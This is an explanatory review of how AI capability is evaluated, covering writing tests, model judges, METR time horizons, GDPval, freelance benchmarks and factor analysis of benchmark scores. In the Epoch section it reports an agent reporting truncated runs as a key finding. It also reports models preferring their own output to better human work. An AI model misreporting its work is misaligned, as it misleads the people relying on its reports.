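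Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, measured predictability directly. Sui gave open models the beginning of a published story and compared the author's next sentence with one the model wrote. Sui measured surprise as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a word. Developers use the same penalty in pretraining. Surprise was typically two to four times as high for the author's sentences as for the model's. For example, if the model's own words have a typical probability of 0.5, three times the surprise means the author's words have a typical probability of 0.5³, or 0.125.

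Some of this gap is built into the method, since a model assigns high probability to its own choices. Sui therefore also measured how much the earlier part of the story raised the probability of the next sentence. The models' sentences followed more predictably from what came before, and this difference was about a quarter larger in creative writing than in essays or news.

Post-training often made models more predictable. The surprise ratio for one Olmo 3 model rose from 2.2 for the base version to 3.3 after instruction training, but barely changed for Llama and Mistral models. This fits a complaint in Read Max that blind quizzes resemble preference training, in which people also choose between two answers. Il Foglio quotes the psychologist Cameron Jones as saying that models learn to be average and inoffensive enough to appeal to almost anyone.

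It is less clear that predictability makes prose bad. Sui found average correlations of only about 0.1 between surprise and writing quality, so surprise accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in quality, though the paper says the two are "strongly" correlated. The quality scores came from a language model trained on experts' choices, and all the models studied were open and much smaller than the frontier models of 2026.

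### Models as judges, and leaderboards

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to compare texts instead. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The questions covered many subjects, most of them more practical than literary fiction.

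The same researchers found several biases in models used as judges. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only about 65% of the time. Some judges also favored longer answers, even when the extra text was repetition, and models seemed to favor their own work. Researchers can correct for order by running each pair both ways and counting only consistent wins. Favoritism is harder to remove, especially if a model's developer also supplies the judge.

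AI judges favor text labeled as human even more strongly than people do, according to research by Wouter Haverals reported in Read Max. Researchers can avoid this bias by hiding the label, but a judge may still recognize a familiar style.

Mirowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind tuned a model judge on experts' preferences to improve Fabula, an app for fiction writers. The app plans a story as scenes and smaller dramatic steps, and its more advanced versions draft several candidates, have a model list their strengths and weaknesses, and keep the best. The researchers say this produces much better stories by their own evaluations. With any such judge, the writing model's scores may rise without readers liking its stories more.

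Some writing leaderboards use people as judges, and others use language models. On Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. It has a separate ranking for creative writing. EQ-Bench's creative writing leaderboard uses a language model as the judge. Both leaderboards convert wins and losses into ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons, so someone reading a single story would hardly notice a ten-point gap.

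Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, so the requests are realistic, but few voters are trained judges of fiction. Its operators found that the length and formatting of responses swayed votes, and introduced a statistical correction for both.

### News, reports and instructions

Readers in a blind comparison can easily miss factual errors, as GPT-3's fake news article about the Methodists showed. They may prefer a model's meeting minutes that read smoothly but give the wrong deadline over clumsy, accurate ones. A fair test of workplace writing therefore needs someone who knows the facts to mark errors separately from style.

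Many tests of factual prose only measure whether readers can tell who wrote it. The Columbia Journalism Review showed readers the openings of five news stories and asked which were real and which were by ChatGPT. It reported an average score of 60% across nearly 1,500 responses, while ChatGPT itself got four out of five right. Readers did a little better than guessing, but the results don't show which openings were clearer or more accurate.

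Readers also use practical texts to judge the sender. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants learned what share of a text AI had written. One did not mind that AI had edited about 10% of an explanation of how to operate industrial equipment, because it seemed only to have filled in gaps. Another thought the writer of a report with no AI involvement must be "very intelligent, capable, and sincere". A manager sending condolences to an employee might reasonably worry more about being judged this way than about the quality of the sentences.

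### Change between generations

In 2020, people could barely tell GPT-3's short news stories from real ones. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers preferred the prompted 2024 models' literary imitations in about 57% of pairs, and the figure in the 2026 Times quiz was 54%. These results don't show a trend over time, because the passages, the human writers and the readers differed between tests, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't mean that models got worse.

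General readers are also of limited use for measuring further progress, since many already liked the 2024 models' prose. Trained writers are more informative because they clearly rejected it. Their verdict changed when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an existing model. A chatbot's ordinary prose can therefore be much worse than what the same model could learn to write. This also means that a developer's post-training choices can improve or spoil a new model's writing whatever happens to its other abilities, as users of GPT-5.2 found.

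Voting leaderboards come closest to repeating a single study design, because voters can compare old and new models in the same pool. They are reasonable evidence that people choose newer models' answers more often. They can't show whether trained writers would now accept prose that Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra writes without fine-tuning.

That question would be fairly cheap to answer. Chakrabarty and Dhillon have published their prompts, and the trained writers earned $75 for every ten judgments of quality. At that rate, having three writers judge each of 150 new pairs would cost about $3,400.

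## Work tasks measured against people's time and standards

Most paid work takes hours or days and produces something that a client or manager has to accept. A blind reading of a page or two can't show whether a model could do such work, so some evaluators compare models with people on work tasks. They may time skilled people on a task and test whether a model can finish it, or ask professionals whether a model's result is as good as a colleague's.

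### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluator estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures.

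For the original version, METR paid people extra for speed or success, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of the METR paper. People failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counted as a two-hour task. It then gave the same tasks to twelve models, with no time limit.

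The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 30 minutes to two hours counts as the same step as going from two hours to eight.

Suppose a model tries 100 tasks, 20 of each length, with these invented results:

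| Human time | Tasks solved | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 18 of 20 (90%) | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 16 of 20 (80%) | 77% |
| 2 hours | 10 of 20 (50%) | 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 of 20 (20%) | 23% |
| 32 hours | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8% |

The best fit has h = 2 hours and b = 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. The curve passes through 80% at 24 minutes, the model's 80% time horizon.

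A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for a task, and the model may finish the same task in ten minutes. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, since this one failed two of the 7.5-minute tasks.

### From two seconds to a working week

The review gives GPT-2 a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, one of 50 minutes, a 1,500-fold rise that works out to one doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks and found the same long-run doubling time of 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

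| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 14.5 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of version 1.1, finds that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation and could no longer grow so quickly. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year.

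The individual values are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% range for GPT-5 ran from 65 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the model solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few long ones for measuring where it would start to fail.

The horizon is also much shorter if the user needs more reliability. METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 50% horizon was about five times as long for GPT-5 and, by the 虎嗅网 figures given earlier, about ten times as long for GPT-6 Astra, so the popular 50% figure increasingly overstates the length of task someone can hand over without checking the result.

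Astra's two published time horizons, 12 hours and about a working week, differ by a factor of three or more. Both figures are second-hand, but the model didn't improve between them, so the most likely cause is a change in the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the current version of METR's test on 20 November. This version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

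### Objections to the time horizon

The estimates for the best models depend on long tasks, which few people have done for METR. In version 1.1, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR also reports that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. METR's method ignores people who fail, so a task that most people fail can look short if one expert finishes it quickly. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

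ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, their times would make the hardest tasks look too short, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some earlier progress look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the fast growth since GPT-5, whose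 horizon was already above 30 minutes.

Another objection is that most of the tasks involve software. METR responded in July 2025 by estimating horizons from nine benchmarks in several fields. Models were improving exponentially in most of them, but their horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A model with a one-hour horizon in coding could thus have a horizon of about a minute in clicking through menus. The later computer-use scores in OpenAI's announcements suggest that this gap has narrowed, but no single number covers all kinds of work.

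The test conditions are also tidier than those in a workplace. METR's original paper scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources and mistakes that can't be undone. Models did worse on the messier tasks but were improving on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. This is reasonable evidence that progress wasn't confined to tidy tasks, but it is weaker support for the time horizons themselves, because even METR's messier tasks could be scored automatically.

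The November version adds tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same models could finish a week of software work, so the difficulty was probably in judging what was worth doing, which a person may be able to judge in a few minutes.

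### GDPval and blind grading by professionals

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to compare models with professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and customer support. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. For example, a lawyer might ask for a brief, or a nurse for a care plan, and include the files a colleague would need. Another professional in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

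When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, the best result of any model. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

A score well above 50%, such as 83%, means that graders usually liked the model's document at least as much as the expert's. It doesn't mean that the model can do 83% of a job. Two equally good professionals would each win half the comparisons that weren't ties. OpenAI noted that Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Part of a high score may come from good formatting, which clients also pay for.

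The tasks also leave out the beginning and end of most real assignments. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that a model could automate a profession. GDPval gives an accountant the necessary files and instructions, whereas at work the accountant may first have to find out that the client's spreadsheet is last year's and ask for the right one.

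### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI took harder tasks from the online freelance market. Their Remote Labor Index has 240 projects in 23 fields, totaling more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project took a professional at least 25 hours and cost about $600. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's result with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

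The best agent at launch succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. In 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of projects. Sampling error on Fable 5's rate is nearly five percentage points either way. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

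Some of the increase comes from a better test setup. The new agents could operate more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each result like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had this setup, and Fable 5 did about twice as well, so the setup can't account for all the progress.

One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable's ring looked much better than earlier models' rings, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the evaluators thought it unprofessional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a set of misshapen, untextured blocks. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work and later found that the builder couldn't use the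 model.

This case also shows why human evaluators are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. For GPT-5.5 it then gave an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure of 6.3%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A judge has to operate the design software to notice a fake, which agents do poorly.

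Results on the Remote Labor Index don't fit METR's curve. Models succeed about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, or slightly more often. Digital art can take a person hours and a model minutes, while models still can't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording. The time a person needs is a reasonable measure of difficulty within software, but it can't be used to predict which projects an agent will finish across mixed freelance work.

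### Full marks and partial marks

More than 300 experts in 55 professional fields contributed to Agents' Last Exam, a set of long work tasks with verifiable results. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, reports in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) that frontier models fully passed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks on average in June 2026.

By November, LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* listed a top score of 75.8. This is about 75 times the figure from five months earlier, but the two are not comparable. The later figure averages partial marks on 122 tasks in a newer version of the test, while the earlier one counts only perfect results on the hardest tasks. A model that meets eight of ten requirements on every task scores 80 by the later method and zero by the earlier one.

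In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 19.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. They think these scores understate the models' ability because safety filters blocked some of the work, so they published a second ranking. It leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and gives partial marks in law and finance, where the main ranking requires a perfect result.

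Kan and colleagues also criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They prefer fields where the strongest models are worth their price, so they left government and real estate out of GDPx. This is sensible for comparing expensive models, but it makes GDPx a poor guide to how much of all office work a model could do, which is closer to what the other two tests are meant to measure.

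### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a trial from early 2026 in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents several of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch expanded the trial into the Epoch Automation Reports, which cover work such as graphic design and planning research projects. Graders hold a model's work to the standard they expect from an employee, using a rubric that lists what the result has to do.

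*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric. Every task still counted as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. The models may also have done less than 65% of the labor, since the rubric items they met may have been the easy ones.

In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment to see how well other models performed. It set the limit on the number of tokens each model could use too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A competent researcher would have suspected the limit, raised it and run the test again. Astra instead reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

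Avoiding the mistake required no difficult mathematics or programming. Astra had the evidence it needed but drew the wrong conclusion, in a report that a busy reader could easily have believed. People make this kind of mistake too. Output limits were also at issue in the dispute over Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*. But delegating work to an agent that makes such mistakes takes a lot of a manager's time, because the manager can find the error only by going back through the experiment.

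Fable 5.1 had a similar problem with design. Epoch asked it for a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style. The examples showed what to leave out, but no written rule covered this. Fable 5.1 produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's overall index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models met the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analyzed a data center. Models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, so asking them to check themselves would not have fixed much.

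The zero pass rate is partly a result of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task before the October report because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, the pass rate will stay near zero however much of the job they take over. The rubric average and the list of removed tasks are better signs of progress.

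### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has estimates from work that its researchers actually delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) was the source of figures that The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported in November:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The percentages are the share of tasks that agents completed without human help. OpenAI warns that its researchers gave agents a different mix of tasks in October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over rather than from more capable models.

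The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work.

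A curve like METR's can turn these figures into rough time horizons. If the middle of each band represents the whole band, the curve crosses 50% at about 2 hours 15 minutes for the two October figures and about 50 minutes for the March figures. At that rate the horizon would double every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the October horizon is less than a fifteenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

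### Why the results disagree

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use almost the same pass mark, since both count a result that is at least as good as a professional's. Yet GPT-5.4 reached 83% on GDPval, while the newer GPT-5.5 reached only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The kind of work explains this gap better than the length of the projects, which can't be the main reason because agents did no worse on longer ones. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, which a language model can write directly. Many freelance clients instead want a video or a 3D model, so the agent has to operate unfamiliar software and look carefully at the result.

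The pass mark explains more of the gap between Epoch's rubric averages and the lack of passes. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 82%, Fable 5.2's average in November, it would meet all ten 14% of the time. A model's rubric scores can therefore rise a great deal while a person still has to finish almost all its work, and then the model can start passing many tasks within a short time.

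Graders also differ in what they know. A stranger comparing two reports can see which is clearer but may not notice that one uses a sales figure the company has since corrected. Epoch's staff would notice such an error in their own work, and it would affect them. They also knew what they wanted before they saw the result, so they may have been stricter than a client who would be happy with any good chart. Automated checks are the most consistent, but METR can use them only where someone has defined success in advance.

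METR and OpenAI may mean different things by an hour of human work. In a small comparison in METR's original paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to complete real tasks from METR's own codebase. METR therefore treats its horizons as the time a skilled newcomer would need. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider about two to eight hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, this difference in familiarity could explain much of the gap between its figures and METR's.

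## Statistical studies of scores across many tests

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short on Epoch AI's own work tasks, but Hong notes that they have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark results. An overall index makes sense only if models that do better on one kind of test usually do better on the others too. Researchers check this with large tables of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test.

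### Correlation and principal components

This small table gives invented scores for five models.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 65 | 75 | 45 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 60 |

A rank correlation measures how far two tests put the models in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and no ties,

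ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's positions on the two tests. From worst to best, the order is A, B, C, D, E for coding and B, A, D, C, E for stories. Four models are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is 0.9 between coding and mathematics and 0.5 between mathematics and stories.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. If the scores are first converted to ranks, the weights here are 0.63 for coding, 0.56 for mathematics and 0.53 for stories, and this first component accounts for 83% of the variance, the total spread in the data. All three weights are positive, so a model that scores high on this component tends to score high on all three. Researchers call such a component a general factor. The second component, which must be uncorrelated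 with the first, accounts for nearly all the remaining variance and mostly reflects whether a model ranks higher in stories or in mathematics. Factor analysis is a similar method that also allows for measurement error in each test.

The results depend heavily on which models are in the table. If A is an old model and E is a new one, a study of recent mid-sized models might include only B, C and D, which would change the correlation between mathematics and story scores from 0.5 to −0.5. Similarly, among pupils aged 5 to 15, reading scores would rise with running speed because older children are better at both.

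### How strongly real scores rise together

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, using a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.68 between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between tests from the same category. Epoch's notes on its method reverse the last two figures, but only the order given here fits its statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them. A model's rank in one field is a good guide to its rank in another, though some of the correlation comes from differences in the models' ages. For example, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

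The median correlation between tests gives a rough estimate of the general factor's share of the variance. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first principal component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. With r = 0.73, this is 78% for five tests and 74% for forty. A study with fewer tests will therefore report a larger general factor even if its tests are no more closely correlated.

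Most studies find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component accounts for 90% of the variance, but it used only five tests and the 19 models with complete scores. Krakauer also cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the figure was 66%. For people, it is usually 40–60%.

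Krakauer, whose paper's title refers to a decline, found that the first component on four tests accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Although this fall would be consistent with models becoming more specialized, it is too weakly supported to show that the general factor is breaking up, because the last group has only four models. By a rough calculation, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance among four models even if their scores were unrelated, because four points can vary in so few ways. The best models had also nearly saturated two of the tests, MMLU and GSM8K, by then, so many of the remaining differences could be noise. Krakauer says the small sample makes such results provisional.

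Kearns (2025) raises a more serious doubt in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing that the factor is often a proxy for model size. Larger language models do better on almost every test, much as older pupils do. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects a set of abilities and the abilities affect the scores, and fitted it to results from a public leaderboard. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on unseen tests better than a rival method based on scale. A bigger training run does raise many scores at once, but the factor may measure the resources a developer put into a language model rather than a single ability.

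### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this shared dimension to put models on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes difficulty. On a test with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.15, a model with an ability of 130 should score about 10%, one at 145 should score 50% and one at 160 should score about 90%.

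METR's time horizon uses the same S-shaped curve, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores. Epoch's method works even though no model has taken every test. If an old and a middling model both took one test, and the middling model and a new one both took a harder test, the middling model links the two tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

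The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, except GPT-6 Astra's, which Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
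| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 151–155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year for models that answer without long reasoning and by 14 points a year for reasoning models. Extending the reasoning trend to September gives a score of about 166, so Astra was roughly on trend. Epoch said that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would multiply the horizon by about seven each year, close to the tenfold yearly growth in METR's own data. However, the two measures share some of their evidence, so they are not fully independent. Epoch also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so comparing the two growth rates can't separate the effect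 of reasoning from other changes in those years.

Existing scores can also change, because Epoch fits all the models and tests together and a new result for one model can shift the others. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch gave the same two models 162.5 and 161.7. A shift of this size doesn't affect the long trend, but it is as large as the lead ProPakistani reported. The two models' ranges also overlap almost completely.

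### One deep ability or many separate ones

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham asked why one dimension explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. He described two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do everything. The scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

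In the deep world, a model trained on mathematics and code should also get better at tasks it wasn't trained for. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every improvement on every test, and general progress continues only until they run out of money or training data.

Burnham's first component, the general factor, explained about half the variance. The second gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague immediately recognized the pattern as typical of Claude. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Burnham took this as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

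This is only weak evidence, as he says. The second component was barely larger than one from random data, and he had to fill in many missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which could itself make one company's models look more alike. But Epoch AI found the same pattern in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026), which compared each Claude model's overall index with separate indices for the two fields. Most generations did better in software engineering and worse in mathematics than their overall index would suggest, though the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

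GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. Lee gives it 170 for mathematics, a record, and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 gets 167. A mathematics index of 170 means Astra's scores on mathematics tests are what Epoch would expect from a model with an overall index of 170. The six-point gap between Astra's two indices is hard to dismiss, but its three-point deficit to Fable 5.1 in software could easily depend on the choice of tests. Astra beat Fable 5.1 on all three tests in the OpenAI coding results given earlier.

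Epoch's method scales all the separate indices to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than coding. They are useful only for comparing models with one another.

The extreme version of the deep world is hard to believe, since developers can evidently improve one skill more than another. The extreme contingent version doesn't easily explain why, as Burnham points out, models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialized systems on many language tasks at once, without developers working on each task separately. He suggests testing models on something truly unusual to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models practised in training, so they can't be sure what would be unusual. Correlations can't settle the question without experiments that change the training and measure what else changes.

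### Writing and creativity

Almost none of this evidence is about writing. The twelve tests that carry 80% of the weight in Burnham's first component cover science questions, mathematics, programming, puzzles, games and computer-aided design, and none of them scores the quality of prose. The index also requires results between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out tests that produce chess-style ratings, which would exclude Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking.

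As a result, a newer model can score higher on the index than an older one but write worse prose. Epoch gives GPT-4.5 a score of 138 and GPT-5.2 a score of 153, but Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing.

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tests creativity with 67 sets of text tasks in six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language, and humor. Across 83 models, one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance between domains. This factor was related to general knowledge and reasoning but separable from both. Telling a model to "be creative" raised its scores far more than turning on its reasoning did, which suggests that the tasks measure something other than problem solving.

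On five tasks that both models and people did, the models' creativity was more uniform across domains than people's. A model that is good at either poems or product ideas is usually good at both, whereas a person who writes good poems may be bad at product ideas. The best person still did better than the best model.

The 81.5% figure probably overstates how unified creativity is. Averaging many tests into six domain scores cancels out much of the variation between individual tests before the analysis starts. The same small panel of language models also judged 24 of the benchmarks. If those judges score polished, confident answers higher, a model that writes that way gains in several domains at once. Beaty and colleagues corrected for differences in the judges' strictness, but this doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. An earlier, smaller study that they cite found that scores agreed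 more within creative domains than across them.

### The case against factor analysis

The ADeLe Team, a group that includes psychologists and computer scientists, thinks factor analysis is the wrong tool for language models. They argue that it works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling a wide range of tests, and that neither condition holds for AI.

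A factor can only reflect differences between the models in the sample. If every model can spell, a spelling test doesn't separate them, and spelling won't appear as a factor however much the models use it. An ability that every model lacks won't appear either. When some models in the next generation have that ability, the factors change. The team points out that studies have found one, two or three factors, depending on the models and tests. They make the same objection to Epoch's index, where a model's score depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data.

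They also say, going too far, that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their skills are uneven. In the invented table, one component accounts for 83% of the variance, yet model D writes worse stories than model C despite beating it at coding and mathematics. Ho and colleagues call their single number over-simplified but defend it as an easy way to follow long trends.

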